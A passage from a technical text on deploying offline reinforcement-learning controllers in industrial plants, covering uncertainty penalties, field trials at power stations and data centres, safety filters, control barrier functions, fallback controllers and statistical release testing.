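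A further approach subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimated value − κ × standard deviation of the estimate

Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, show how much this penalty can matter. They trained a controller for a simulated reactor that gives off heat as it makes a polymer, using records of 100 start-ups run by conventional controllers with various tunings. The coolant temperature in those records stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, although the new controller could set it anywhere from 280 to 400 K.

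With κ at zero, 13 of 15 test runs failed. In those runs, the controller set the coolant to 400 K after a median of ten hours, and the reactor overheated uncontrollably, peaking above 550 K. The value function had no data near 400 K, so it returned the average value of the training records there, and the score did not show that this was a guess. With κ at 3, none of the 15 runs failed and the temperature never passed 355.7 K. The median reward was 13,464, compared with 12,327 for the best recorded start-up, because the controller could combine good decisions from different recorded start-ups.

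If the model is well calibrated, the true value of any single action chosen in advance has a 99.87% probability of exceeding its score at κ = 3. But the controller picks the best of several hundred candidates, so the chosen action is more likely than most to be one whose value the model overestimated. Chan and colleagues also chose κ using the same three sequences of measurement noise they report results on, and they didn't vary the starting state or the plant.

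### DeepThermal at four coal-fired power stations

Engineers can train a policy on data from a learned model of the plant as well as on the plant's records, provided they limit which of the model's predictions the policy uses. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *DeepThermal* to improve combustion in coal-fired power stations, and report deploying the system at four large stations in China.

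The researchers trained the controller on one to two years of records from each generating unit, leaving out older data because the equipment had since changed or worn. They combined related readings from more than 800 sensors, which left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, such as adjustments to air valves. One reading every 20 to 30 seconds gave one to two million records. The reward was weighted 80% toward combustion efficiency and 20% toward reducing nitrogen oxides, while a separate function measured violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature.

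The plant model is a neural network arranged in the order of the physical process, from grinding the coal to burning it and raising steam. Starting from a real recorded state, it predicts what would happen if the policy controlled the plant for a few steps. Each prediction then goes through two checks, and the results determine how the training uses it.

The first check adds small random changes to the model's input several times and measures how much the output varies. If tiny changes in a valve position cause large changes in the predicted furnace temperature, the algorithm discards the prediction. The second check estimates how common that combination of state and action is in the records. The algorithm keeps rare combinations but reduces their reward:

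reward used in training = predicted reward ÷ (1 + κ × shortfall in data density)

A predicted reward of 10 becomes 5 if κ times the shortfall is 1. Rare actions can still be chosen if their predicted reward is high enough, so the policy can go somewhat beyond past practice.

How strict the checks should be depends on the data. In tests on a simulated running robot, a lenient first check worked better with varied records, and a stricter one worked better with records from a single policy. A plant's engineers have to decide how strict to make the checks before they can see how the trained policy performs.

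The published plant results come from Nanning, one of the four stations. In tests of 1 to 1.5 hours, operators adjusted the unit as the policy recommended, and Zhan and colleagues compared combustion efficiency with its value at the start. The largest increases were 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at loads of 270, 290 and 310 megawatts, respectively. Nitrogen oxides stayed fairly stable. The ash contained less unburnt carbon, which supports the finding of better combustion.

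Zhan and colleagues estimate that a 0.5% gain on a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests had no matching hour under ordinary control, and the figures are peaks, not averages. A change in coal quality or closer attention from an operator could explain part of the gain. The tests are better evidence that operators could safely follow the recommendations for an hour than that the station would save that much coal in a year.

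### Cooling a commercial data centre

Zhan also led a longer trial in which an offline policy had direct control. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the policy for two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The records, taken at five-minute intervals, covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). The policy set the fan speed and the opening of the cold-water valve for each air-cooling unit.

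Conventional controllers had produced the records, so the range of actions was narrow. To compensate, the researchers built physical knowledge into the model. It links each cooling unit to the temperature sensors near it and learns to predict changes forwards and backwards in time. The two predictions should be equal and opposite, so training penalises the policy for actions where they disagree, as well as for departing from recorded actions. The reward also included a formula for fan power, which rises with the cube of fan speed, so the policy didn't have to learn from the records that a 10% cut in speed saves 27% of a fan's power.

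The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024 with no temperature violations. The cooling units' electricity use, measured relative to the servers', fell by 14 to 21%. The units use about 4 to 6% as much electricity as the servers, so the saving equals roughly 1% of the servers' consumption.

The 21% figure comes from comparing a day in November with a few hours in May, and outside conditions may have differed. Two other comparisons are more convincing. In one, the policy ran four units for 14 days, then the old controllers ran them for 14 days, and the policy used less energy at every level of server load. In the other, the researchers switched to the policy while the load and the temperature of the incoming water were steady, and energy use fell.

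The researchers also compared methods on a small test rig with 22 servers, where exceeding the temperature limit would do little harm. CQL and an older RL method saved energy but performed poorly on temperature safety. CQL keeps its value estimates low for actions missing from the records, but this doesn't ensure safe temperatures.

### Correcting actions with an input-convex network

An offline policy can also be safe but sluggish, settling slowly or slightly away from its target. Durkin and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Shell, address this by adjusting each action just before the controller applies it. They train a second network on the same records to predict a cost, which is the distance of the polymer concentration and temperature from their setpoints. The controller then moves the proposed action a small way downhill:

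corrected action = proposed action − η × slope of the predicted cost

Suppose the predicted cost of a coolant temperature a is (a − 342)² and the policy proposes 345 K. The slope at 345 K is 6, so with η = 0.1 the correction lowers the temperature by 0.6 K, to 344.4 K.

With an ordinary network, the predicted cost could have several dips, and following the slope downhill might lead to one that isn't the lowest. An input-convex network is restricted so that, in any plant state, the predicted cost is a bowl-shaped function of the action, and following the slope downhill leads towards the lowest predicted cost. The restriction made predictions less accurate, with an average error of 2.20 against 0.47 for an ordinary network, but it gave steadier corrections and better control. For the coolant, the two networks often recommended moves in opposite directions.

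The tests used a simulated polymer reactor in three situations: start-up, a change to a lower polymer concentration at a higher temperature, and the reverse change. Conventional controllers with random tunings supplied 100 runs of 100 hours for each. In the scores below, 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 is the best:

| Situation | Recorded runs | Behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning, corrected | IQL | IQL, corrected |
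|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Change down | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Change up | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

Correction greatly improved behaviour cloning, which had copied the slow responses common in the records, but it also caused some overshoot. It hardly changed IQL's average. At start-up, it lowered IQL's average slightly but raised the worst run from 72.7 to 81.1, a trade-off many plant operators would accept.

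Durkin and colleagues describe the correction as a safety layer, but in these tests the cost measured only distance from the setpoints. A temperature limit would have to be added to the cost or enforced separately. The cost network learned from the same records as the policy, so its slope may also be wrong in conditions those records don't cover.

### What a fixed rule leaves out of the records

None of these methods can recover information that the records don't contain. Suppose the column's old controller always set the steam, in tonnes an hour, to a tenth of the feed rate. When the feed rose from 100 to 120 tonnes an hour, the steam rose from 10 to 12 and purity fell by 1 point. At least two explanations fit:

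- Each extra tonne of feed lowers purity by 0.05 points, and steam has no effect.
- Each extra tonne of feed lowers purity by 0.15 points, and each extra tonne of steam raises it by 1 point.

The first implies that the controller should cut the steam to save money, and the second implies that cutting it would spoil the product. Even a million records made under the same rule would fit both equally well.

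Engineers could settle the question with small, approved departures from the rule, holding the feed at 100 tonnes and alternating the steam between 9.5 and 10.5 tonnes. Purity would not change under the first explanation but would differ by 1 point under the second. If individual readings vary randomly by about 1 point, 18 independent readings at each setting would make that difference three times its standard error. At one reading an hour, the test would take 36 hours. It would not show what happens when steam is cut to 5 tonnes.

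In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues at Google (2018) found that the existing controllers in a large data centre had operated in too narrow a range for their records to support a good model. They therefore varied each fan and valve at random for three hours, keeping to a range that past operation had shown to be safe and limiting the size of each change, and trained a model on the resulting data. For comparison, they trained a second model on a week of ordinary records, 56 times as much data, and a third on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it currently estimated to be best.

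Each model then ran the cooling for about a day. The average cost of control was 110.2 with the random moves, 117.9 with the ordinary records and 140.4 with the third model. These figures cover only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target, and conditions differed somewhat between the days. Still, the third model did worst even though it was trained on a wider range of actions than the second, which suggests that the moves need to be independent of the plant's state as well as varied.

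Records of start-ups and product changes are more varied than those of a unit in steady automatic operation, because different operators often do some of the work manually. *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents seven simulated tasks that reproduce the narrow data deployed control systems generate, along with delays and outside disturbances. Offline methods current at the time often struggled to outperform the controller that had produced the data. The method in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) has since achieved the best score on four of the seven tasks, so algorithms are still improving. But a plant owner with narrow records may gain more from a few days of approved test moves than from a newer algorithm.

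### The policy's first day on the plant

Offline training can't trip the plant, because the policy takes no actions there. The danger comes on the first day of operation, when the policy first uses its estimates to control the real process. One unfamiliar action can take the plant to a state where the estimates are even less reliable, and *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such errors compound. If each decision had a 1% chance of taking the column outside the recorded range, the chance of this happening at least once in the first day's 144 decisions would be about 76%.

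A short successful trial is weak evidence that a controller is safe. In the failed runs that Chan and colleagues report, the reactor typically ran for ten hours before the controller made its disastrous move, so a trial as short as those at Nanning would have missed it. Accuracy on old records is also weak evidence. Two of their value functions predicted unseen records almost equally well. But with a penalty of one standard deviation, the controller using one kept the reactor within familiar conditions after the first 20 hours, while the controller using the other typically ran it outside them the whole time.

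At first, the operator of the Chinese data centre let the offline policy control only four of the 11 cooling units in a room and left the rest under their existing controllers.

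## Limiting what the controller can do to the plant

Because the policy controlled only four cooling units, even a very bad action could affect only part of the room. Engineers can limit a controller in several other ways, and a well-protected plant applies them in sequence. The controller can change only certain settings, with limits on how far and how fast. A safety filter then checks each action against the plant's current state. If that isn't enough, a fallback controller takes over, and the safety instrumented system can still shut the plant down.

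### Restricting the settings and the size of each change

The simplest barrier is a list of the settings the controller can write to. On the column, the list contains two setpoints. It leaves out the alarm limits, the trip settings and the tuning constants of the PID loops, because a controller that could change those could disable the safeguards against its own mistakes. The distributed control system should enforce the list and the permitted ranges, so that a fault in the learning software can't bypass them. Bedei and colleagues also built the range into their engine controller's policy by passing its output through a function that levels off at both ends of the range, so the policy couldn't output a value outside it.

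Limits on the rate of change give people and other equipment time to respond. Suppose the steam flow to the column can change by at most 0.5 tonnes an hour at each ten-minute decision. A cut from 12 to 8 tonnes an hour then takes eight decisions, or more than an hour. Small cuts can still add up to a large one, so engineers also need to limit how far the flow can move from its normal value, perhaps to 1 tonne an hour.

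A rate limit also slows recovery. If the steam is too low, the controller takes as long to restore it as it would to lower it by the same amount. Engineers can allow faster moves back towards the normal setting than away from it, but they have to check that the faster return is safe, because a sudden rise in steam can carry liquid up the column and flood it.

None of these limits depends on the state of the plant, so they still hold when a sensor is faulty. But a permitted move can still be wrong for the conditions, as with the clamp on the column's level setpoint.

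### How much room a safety filter has to leave

A safety filter does take the plant's state into account. Consider a tank that collects the column's product. Its level is 80%, and the engineers want it never to pass 90%. The controller makes a decision every five minutes. If the level is still rising at the next decision, a backup can close the inlet and open the outlet, but it needs three more minutes to stop the rise. An action that the filter approves now may therefore keep the level rising for eight minutes, so the fastest rise it can allow is:

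(90 − 80) ÷ (5 + 3) = 1.25 points a minute

Now suppose the level gauge reads four points low, showing 80% when the true level is 84%. The filter still allows a rise of 1.25 points a minute, so after eight minutes the true level is 84 + 10 = 94%. The gauge shows 90%, so going by the plant's records, the filter would seem to have worked perfectly.

Engineers can subtract the largest gauge error they expect, which lowers the permitted rise to 0.75 points a minute. The table compares this with the original filter and with one whose designers forgot the backup's three minutes:

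| Filter | Gauge | Allowed rise (points a minute) | Highest true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the backup's three minutes | Accurate | 2 | 96% |
| Includes the three minutes | Accurate | 1.25 | 90% |
| Includes the three minutes | Reads 4 points low | 1.25 | 94% |
| Also subtracts 4 points for gauge error | Accurate | 0.75 | 86% |
| Also subtracts 4 points for gauge error | Reads 4 points low | 0.75 | 90% |

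If a feed surge could add another 0.5 points a minute after the filter approves an action, the permitted rise falls to 0.25. Each margin is reasonable, but together they remove 80% of the controller's freedom.

### A learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed an early filter that learns what it needs from data. They had data-centre cooling in mind, where temperatures and pressures must stay below set limits. Their filter predicts each limited quantity one step ahead:

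next reading ≈ current reading + g₁ × action 1 + g₂ × action 2 + …

A small neural network calculates the g's, which measure how strongly each action affects the reading in the current state. The filter then changes the proposed actions by the smallest amount, measured as the sum of squared changes, that keeps the predicted reading within its limit.

Suppose that opening the tank's inlet valve by 1% raises the level by 2 points over the next step, and opening the outlet valve by 1% lowers it by 1 point. The level is 80%, and the engineers have set the filter's limit at 85% to leave some slack. The controller proposes to open the inlet by 5% and leave the outlet alone, which would raise the level to 90%, 5 points over the limit. The filter divides this excess by the sum of the squared valve effects, 2² + 1², which gives 1. It then multiplies each valve's effect by 1 and subtracts the result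 from the proposed change, so the inlet opens by 5 − 2 = 3% and the outlet by 0 − (−1) = 1%. The predicted level is then 80 + 6 − 1 = 85%.

This takes almost no computing time, but the formula assumes that at most one limit matters at any moment. It also assumes that one step of warning is enough, so a steam cut that spoils the column's product an hour later would pass the check.

Dalal and colleagues trained the prediction model on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay clear of walls. With the filter in place, the RL algorithm never broke a limit in ten training runs per task. Penalising the controller for going near the walls still allowed violations at every setting they tried. They also found that a model with a lower prediction error could make a worse filter. Holding one random action for a whole episode gave data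 that was easier to fit, but choosing a new random action at each step gave better protection. A plant's engineers would have to get similarly varied data without breaking the limits the filter is meant to enforce.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the approach to a limit as the limit gets closer. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to work on safe sets in the 1940s. Engineers first choose a function h that is positive or zero when the plant is safe and negative when it isn't. For the tank, h = 90 − level. The filter then makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies:

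rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If α is 0.125 per minute, the level may rise by at most 1.25 points a minute at 80%, by 0.5 at 86%, and not at all at 90%. At 92%, h is −2 and the rule requires the level to fall by at least 0.25 points a minute. Ames and colleagues stress that the rule brings a system back after it crosses its limit, since noise and modelling errors may push a real system over. More general versions replace α × h with any increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.

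The filter needs an equation for how the plant's state changes by itself and how each action alters that change. In every state, at least one available action must also satisfy the rule, which is hard to guarantee because real valves have limited flow. Suppose a surge raises the tank's level by 2 percentage points a minute and a fully open outlet lowers it by only 1.5. The level will rise by at least 0.5 points a minute whatever the controller does, so above 86% no action satisfies the rule. Engineers then have to choose a more cautious h so that the filter starts to act earlier.

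The guarantee also assumes that the controller can adjust its action continuously. With α at 0.5 per minute, the rule would allow the level to rise by 5 points a minute at 80%. If the next decision were five minutes away, the tank would be full after four minutes and then overflow. An α of 0.125 per minute works for the tank because it is one divided by eight minutes, the longest an action may last.

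### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter checks further ahead. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) allows an action only if it can find a backup plan, which is a sequence of later actions that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a region engineers already know to be safe. On the column, that region might be a level between 40 and 60%, with ordinary control holding the level there.

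At each decision, the filter searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the controller proposed. If it finds one, it applies that first action. Otherwise it follows the rest of the last plan it found, and once that plan runs out, it hands over to the controller for the safe region.

A predictive filter suits the column's steam cut, which looks harmless at first. In the earlier example, a deep cut at a level of 75% raises the level to 95%, past the trip at 90%. A filter that looked only one minute ahead would approve the cut, but one that looked further ahead would predict the rise and reduce the cut. The full cut brings down 25 points of liquid, while the drain removes 5. If the liquid falls in proportion to the cut, four-fifths of the cut would bring down 20 points and the level would reach exactly 90%, so the filter would allow slightly less than four-fifths.

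The filter needs much more than a one-step check does: a model that is accurate over the whole plan, an estimate of how wrong the model may be, and a safe region with a controller that works there. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits so that the plan leaves room for prediction errors. They demonstrated the filter on a simulated pendulum.

In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing an accurate plant model. They use RL to learn the parameters of this type of filter, while keeping a mathematical structure that allows a formal safety certificate. Their results are numerical, so the method hasn't yet been tested against physical faults such as a sticking valve.

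### Limits on average and limits at every step

Filters check every action, whereas the standard constrained form of RL limits violations only on average. But even a limit on the risk at each step may allow frequent violations. Suppose each decision independently has a 99.9% chance of keeping the tank within its limits. At 288 decisions a day, there is a 25% chance of at least one violation on any given day. A 99.9% chance of a full year without violations would require the risk at each decision to be about one in 105 million. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore define safety as the probability that the system stays within its limits at all times.

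*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of catastrophic failure to be exactly zero. Nobody can establish that for a real plant, but it can be true of a model with bounded disturbances. Whether the result applies to the plant then depends on how well those bounds describe the plant's actual disturbances.

Filters can protect the plant during training as well as afterwards. A sound filter works equally well with an untrained policy, because it treats an unsafe action the same way whatever the cause. Other methods build the limits into how the controller chooses actions. Bloor and colleagues describe one by Pan and colleagues, in which learned functions predict the largest future violation and the controller chooses only among actions that stay within the limit by a margin. Burtea and Tsay's method instead solves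 a constrained optimisation each time the trained controller acts, which guarantees permitted actions in deployment when engineers can write the limits down exactly.

### Handing over to the fallback controller

Correcting individual actions may not be enough if the policy keeps outputting bad ones or its computer stops responding. Engineers can then switch to the fallback controller. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a monitor, a switch and a backup controller placed between the complex controller and the plant. The paper's example of a backup is an aircraft system that avoids hitting the ground by performing a preset roll and pull-up.

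*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives a simple form of the switching rule. If the predicted next state is in the safe set, the proposed action goes through, and otherwise the backup's action does. The difficulty is in defining the safe set, which should contain only states from which the backup can still recover. These may be far fewer than the states within the limits. The tank filter that ignored the three minutes wrongly treated every state within the limit as safe. At a rise of 2 points a minute, the level at the next decision is 90%, still within the limit, but the backup can't stop it before 96%.

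Engineers have to work out the states from which the backup controller can recover the plant. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing time and caution. Simple conditions worked out in advance are quick to check, but they may trigger a switch to the backup unnecessarily. The backup is often a PID controller tuned near normal operation, so engineers also have to test it from the unusual states in which a learning controller might leave the plant.

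The monitor should act when the controller fails to respond in time, as well as when it detects danger. In the engine experiment, Bedei and colleagues ran the policy on a small computer that couldn't guarantee an answer in time. They allowed it 9 milliseconds, which was enough in more than 99.9% of combustion cycles. For the rest, safety monitoring on separate real-time hardware served as the final fallback. A plant controller has minutes rather than milliseconds to respond, but the monitor still needs a timer to detect a missed deadline.

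Control should return to the learning controller only when the plant is well clear of the limit. If the fallback controller took over the tank at 85% and handed it back at 84%, the two controllers might swap every few minutes. Handing back at 60% would prevent this.

### The independent trip

The safety instrumented system is the last barrier, and the learning controller should have no way to write to it. Functional safety standards govern how reliable this system must be. If the tank has a separate high-level trip at 95%, the four-point gauge error leaves the true level at 94%, just below the trip. With a six-point error, the level would be heading for 96% and the trip would have to act. It could still do so because it has its own sensor.

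A filter is useful partly because it reduces how often the trip has to act. In the earlier hazard study, random setpoints shortened the expected interval between overfills of the column from 10,000 years to about 1,000. A filter that stopped nine in ten of the dangerous rises in level that these setpoints cause would lengthen the interval to about 5,000 years. The gain would be smaller if the filter shared a gauge with the operators' alarm.

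### A physics-based teacher for a walking robot

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) combines a fallback with training on a real four-legged robot. The learning controller, called the "student", acts freely while the robot stays in an inner region well within its safety limits. When the robot reaches the edge of this region, a trigger hands control to a "teacher", a controller based on the physics of the robot's body. The margin between the inner region and the true limits allows for delays in sensing, computing and movement, much as the tank's filter allows for the backup's three minutes.

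Each time the teacher takes over, it uses the latest sensor readings to update a simple linear model and calculates a control rule that brings the robot back inside the inner region. The proof that this works assumes a bound on the model's error. If the estimated error exceeds the bound, the teacher adds a correction to its actions.

The student also learns from the teacher's rescues. The software stores them separately from the student's own experience and uses a larger share of them in training when the robot is close to its limits. Ordinary training would rarely use them, because they make up a small part of the data.

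The real robot had to stay within 0.6 metres a second of its target speed and within 12 centimetres of its target body height. A policy trained in a simulator with an earlier method broke these limits on the real robot, and so did a version that kept learning there. With the teacher in place, the robot stayed within the limits, even when the researchers kicked it, pushed it or dropped a load of about 4 pounds on its back. After 20 episodes of 15 seconds each, they switched the teacher off for one episode, and the student stayed safe without it.

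A second test used a simulated robot on rough, icy ground. With one earlier fallback design the robot fell, and with another it collided. The teacher alone completed the course in 55.5 seconds, while the student and teacher together took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy. The result supports Mao and colleagues' argument that older fallbacks are unreliable when conditions differ from the model behind them, but it comes from a single simulated course.

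The robot made 30 decisions a second, or 9,000 in 300 seconds. The tank's controller would need a month to make as many, and the column's controller would need about two months. A month or two is short for live training, but the robot had already trained in a simulator.

The larger obstacle is that engineers would have to prove that the teacher could rescue the column from every state at the edge of the inner region, using a model that might omit something as important as the liquid on the trays. A robot's body can be modeled with ten variables, and sensors show the effect of an action almost at once. A column has far more variables, many of them unmeasured, and responds much more slowly. A failed rescue would also do far more damage at a refinery than in a robot laboratory. Mao and colleagues have shown that a machine can learn safely under supervision when a good physical model is available,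 but few plants have a model that good.

### When the model is wrong or no action is allowed

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. If the tank's level unexpectedly reaches 92%, for example, every plan starts outside the limit, so the filter's optimisation has no solution. They add a second optimisation that permits violations but penalises them, so it always has a solution and guides the plant back to states where the original filter works. They tested it on numerical examples.

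Conflicting limits can also leave no permitted action. Suppose the tank must send at least 60 tonnes an hour downstream to stay below 90%, but the next unit can accept only 50, so no outflow satisfies both limits. Such conflicts become harder to rule out as the number of limits grows, and Google's controller for commercial cooling systems had 83 constraints.

Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with limits that conflict. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) designs the limits so that they are always compatible, but doesn't yet account for limits on the actions themselves, which every valve has. *SafeSpace* (2026) adds variables to the optimisation so that it still has a solution, and applies the method to spacecraft with very restricted actuators. *FAITH* (2026) trains a network that returns an action even when none is acceptable,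 but its protection is only as reliable as its learned estimate of danger.

When the limits cannot all be met, an algorithm that always finds an answer has to break at least one of them. Engineers should decide beforehand which limits can give way, and in what order. They might accept off-specification product before a high tank level, and shut down the unit before they let the tank overflow. Otherwise, the weights in the optimisation will determine which limits are broken in an emergency.

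### Policies that come to depend on the filter

A filter can hide a bad policy. Suppose the controller proposes raising the tank level by 5 percentage points a minute and the filter cuts this to 1.25. The reward depends on what the plant does, so it is the same as if the controller had proposed 1.25, and training does not discourage the larger proposal. If someone later switches off the filter for maintenance, the same proposal would raise the level from 80% to 90% in two minutes.

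Oh and colleagues report that policies trained without regard to a filter may also keep triggering it, which can make the system oscillate. They proved that filtering needn't reduce long-run performance if the controller trains and operates with the same filter. In their tests on simulated robot tasks, no violations occurred during training, and the final policies did at least as well as unfiltered ones.

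The proof assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, and a process that doesn't change over time. Plants do change, and a filter with wide safety margins blocks many safe actions. The tank's most cautious filter, which allows 0.25 points a minute, could well cost the plant money.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) suggests reducing this dependence by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of each correction. The controller then learns from the filter's interventions without having to break a limit first. Bedei and colleagues used a similar penalty on their engine. In the operating range described earlier, the monitoring still had to correct just over half of the actions after 12,500 cycles and about one in eight after 27,000.

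The researchers later switched the monitoring off while training the controller to burn more ethanol in the engine, because they hadn't measured the safe limits for the new conditions. They made the exploration gentler and let the policy change slowly. In validation runs, the number of cycles over the pressure limit fell from 159 at the start to 4 after 120,000 cycles. The 159 violations were acceptable because they were small and the test bench had a conservative limit, but they might not be acceptable on a live plant. Engineers should therefore link the filter to the switch that puts the learning controller in charge, so that the fallback controller takes over automatically if the filter stops.

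## Testing whether a trained controller is fit to go live

Filters and fallback controllers limit the harm a bad policy can do, but someone still has to decide whether to connect a new policy to the plant. Because the policy has never controlled the real equipment, the evidence for that decision has to come from simulated runs, records of the controller already in charge (the incumbent), or a few short supervised trials.

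### What a clean record proves

Suppose the column's new controller completes n independent simulated weeks without a failure. By the calculation used earlier for trips, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They give it for series of more than 30.

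If a controller runs for 60 weeks without a failure, that supports the claim that its failure rate is at most 5% a week, which would mean two or three failures a year. Supporting a limit of 0.1% a week, or one failure in about 19 years, takes 3,000 weeks without a failure. Collecting 3,000 weeks on the live column would take 57 years, but 20 computers each running the simulator at 1,000 times real speed would need about 25 hours.

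The rule assumes that engineers test only one controller, once. If they retrain after every failure and start a new 60-week series, a bad version can eventually pass by chance. A version that fails in 5% of weeks has a 4.6% chance of passing, and after 20 such versions there is a 61% chance that at least one has passed. Engineers therefore have to count the versions they rejected and set a stricter test for later ones. They also cannot dismiss a single failure as bad luck, because a test that allows one failure needs 93 weeks to support the 5% bound.

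### Why the tests have to be independent

The calculation also fails if the tests resemble one another too closely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study this problem for the protection system of a nuclear power station. Their model has two numbers: the failure rate x, and the chance λ that one failure follows directly after another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes. The chance that all n tests pass is:

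(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

For a controller that fails 5% of its tests, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance that 60 tests all pass | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 4.6% | 59 |
| 50% | 20% | 112 |
| 90% | 70% | 559 |
| 100% | 95% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the first test decides all the others, so repeating it adds nothing.

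An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao calculate how much confidence remains for an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated and assumes the worst about how they are correlated. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero, because an extremely long clean record starts to look more like the result of easy tests, or of a checking program that missed the failures, than of a good system. In a related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) conclude that testing is futile unless the assessor already has a certain amount of confidence in the system before testing starts.

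Independent tests are easier to arrange for a protection system than for a column, because a protection system acts only rarely and its state effectively resets each time. A column runs for months, so 60 consecutive days of operation share the same fouled heat exchanger and perhaps the same feed, and may provide little more evidence than one test. In a simulator, engineers can draw a new starting level, feed, gauge error and set of faults for every run. They should draw these in the proportions that will occur at the real plant, or the failure rate they measure will not apply to it.

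### Using real runs to correct simulated ones

Simulated runs, however many there are, can only put an upper limit on how often the controller fails in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't model the liquid on the column's trays, a controller that makes deep cuts to the steam could pass 3,000 simulated weeks and then flood the real column in its first week of operation.

A few real runs can correct the simulated figure. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots that handle objects. They repeat each real test in the simulator and use the differences to adjust the simulated average:

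estimated real failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

Suppose 1% of 2,000 simulated runs fail. In 50 runs carried out both in the simulator and in reality, one fails in the simulator and three fail in reality. The correction is 2 ÷ 50, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 5%. With only 50 pairs, that estimate is still very uncertain. In robot experiments that used this method, adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20 to 25%, but in one case the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce it at all.

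For a plant's first release, each pair of simulated and real runs used to correct the simulator's estimates requires an untested controller to run the plant. It would be a mistake to use the incumbent controller's runs instead. In the Darmstadt heating network, the simulator predicted the temperature deviation correctly under the conventional rules but greatly underestimated it under RL, so a correction based on the conventional rules would have been zero.

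### How DEPLOY-RL searches for failures

Random tests spend most of their runs on conditions that the controller handles easily. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a release test that looks for the boundary between the conditions a controller can handle and those it can't. Engineers first write a "deployment contract", which lists the conditions the controller must cope with, such as sensor noise, delays and drift, and how often each should occur. The contract also sets the highest acceptable failure rate, 5% in the paper, and names a fallback controller.

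Each simulated run gets a score:

score = 1 − (0.5 × rate of limit violations + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

Tail risk measures how bad the worst outcomes are. A run fails if it scores below 0.8. If the three terms were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be 0.82 and the run would pass, despite a violation rate of 10%. A plant where any violation is serious would need a stricter score.

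After 50 initial runs, a statistical model predicts the score in untried conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The software then chooses the next condition to simulate, favouring those with a predicted score near 0.8, high uncertainty and a high frequency in the contract. For example, a run with moderate noise and a delay could change the verdict if the predicted score is 0.81, give or take 0.05, whereas another run with light sensor noise would add little information if the model predicts 0.95 with little uncertainty.

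DEPLOY-RL's search used an average of 152 runs per controller. The claim that it is about twice as efficient is based on a comparison with two other methods, which used 280 and 320. The next most efficient method, an existing boundary-search method called Straddle, used 185.

### From the search to a verdict

A small neural network uses the search results to estimate the risk that the controller is unsafe, meaning that it fails in more than 5% of the contract's conditions. Jang and colleagues trained the network on 200 other controllers, then used about 500 more to measure how badly it underestimates risk. They labelled each of these as safe or unsafe from fresh simulated runs. The error is zero for a safe controller and 1 minus the network's estimate for an unsafe one, so an unsafe controller with an estimated risk of 0.98 has an error of 0.02.

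The software sorts the 500 errors from smallest to largest and uses the 451st as a safety margin, which leaves 49 errors, just under a tenth, above it. Statisticians call this conformal calibration. The verdict is to deploy if the estimated risk plus the margin is at most 5%, and not to deploy if the estimate alone is above 5%. Otherwise, the method abstains and the fallback controller runs the plant. With a margin of 2 percentage points, an estimate of 2% leads to deployment, 4% to abstention and 9% to rejection.

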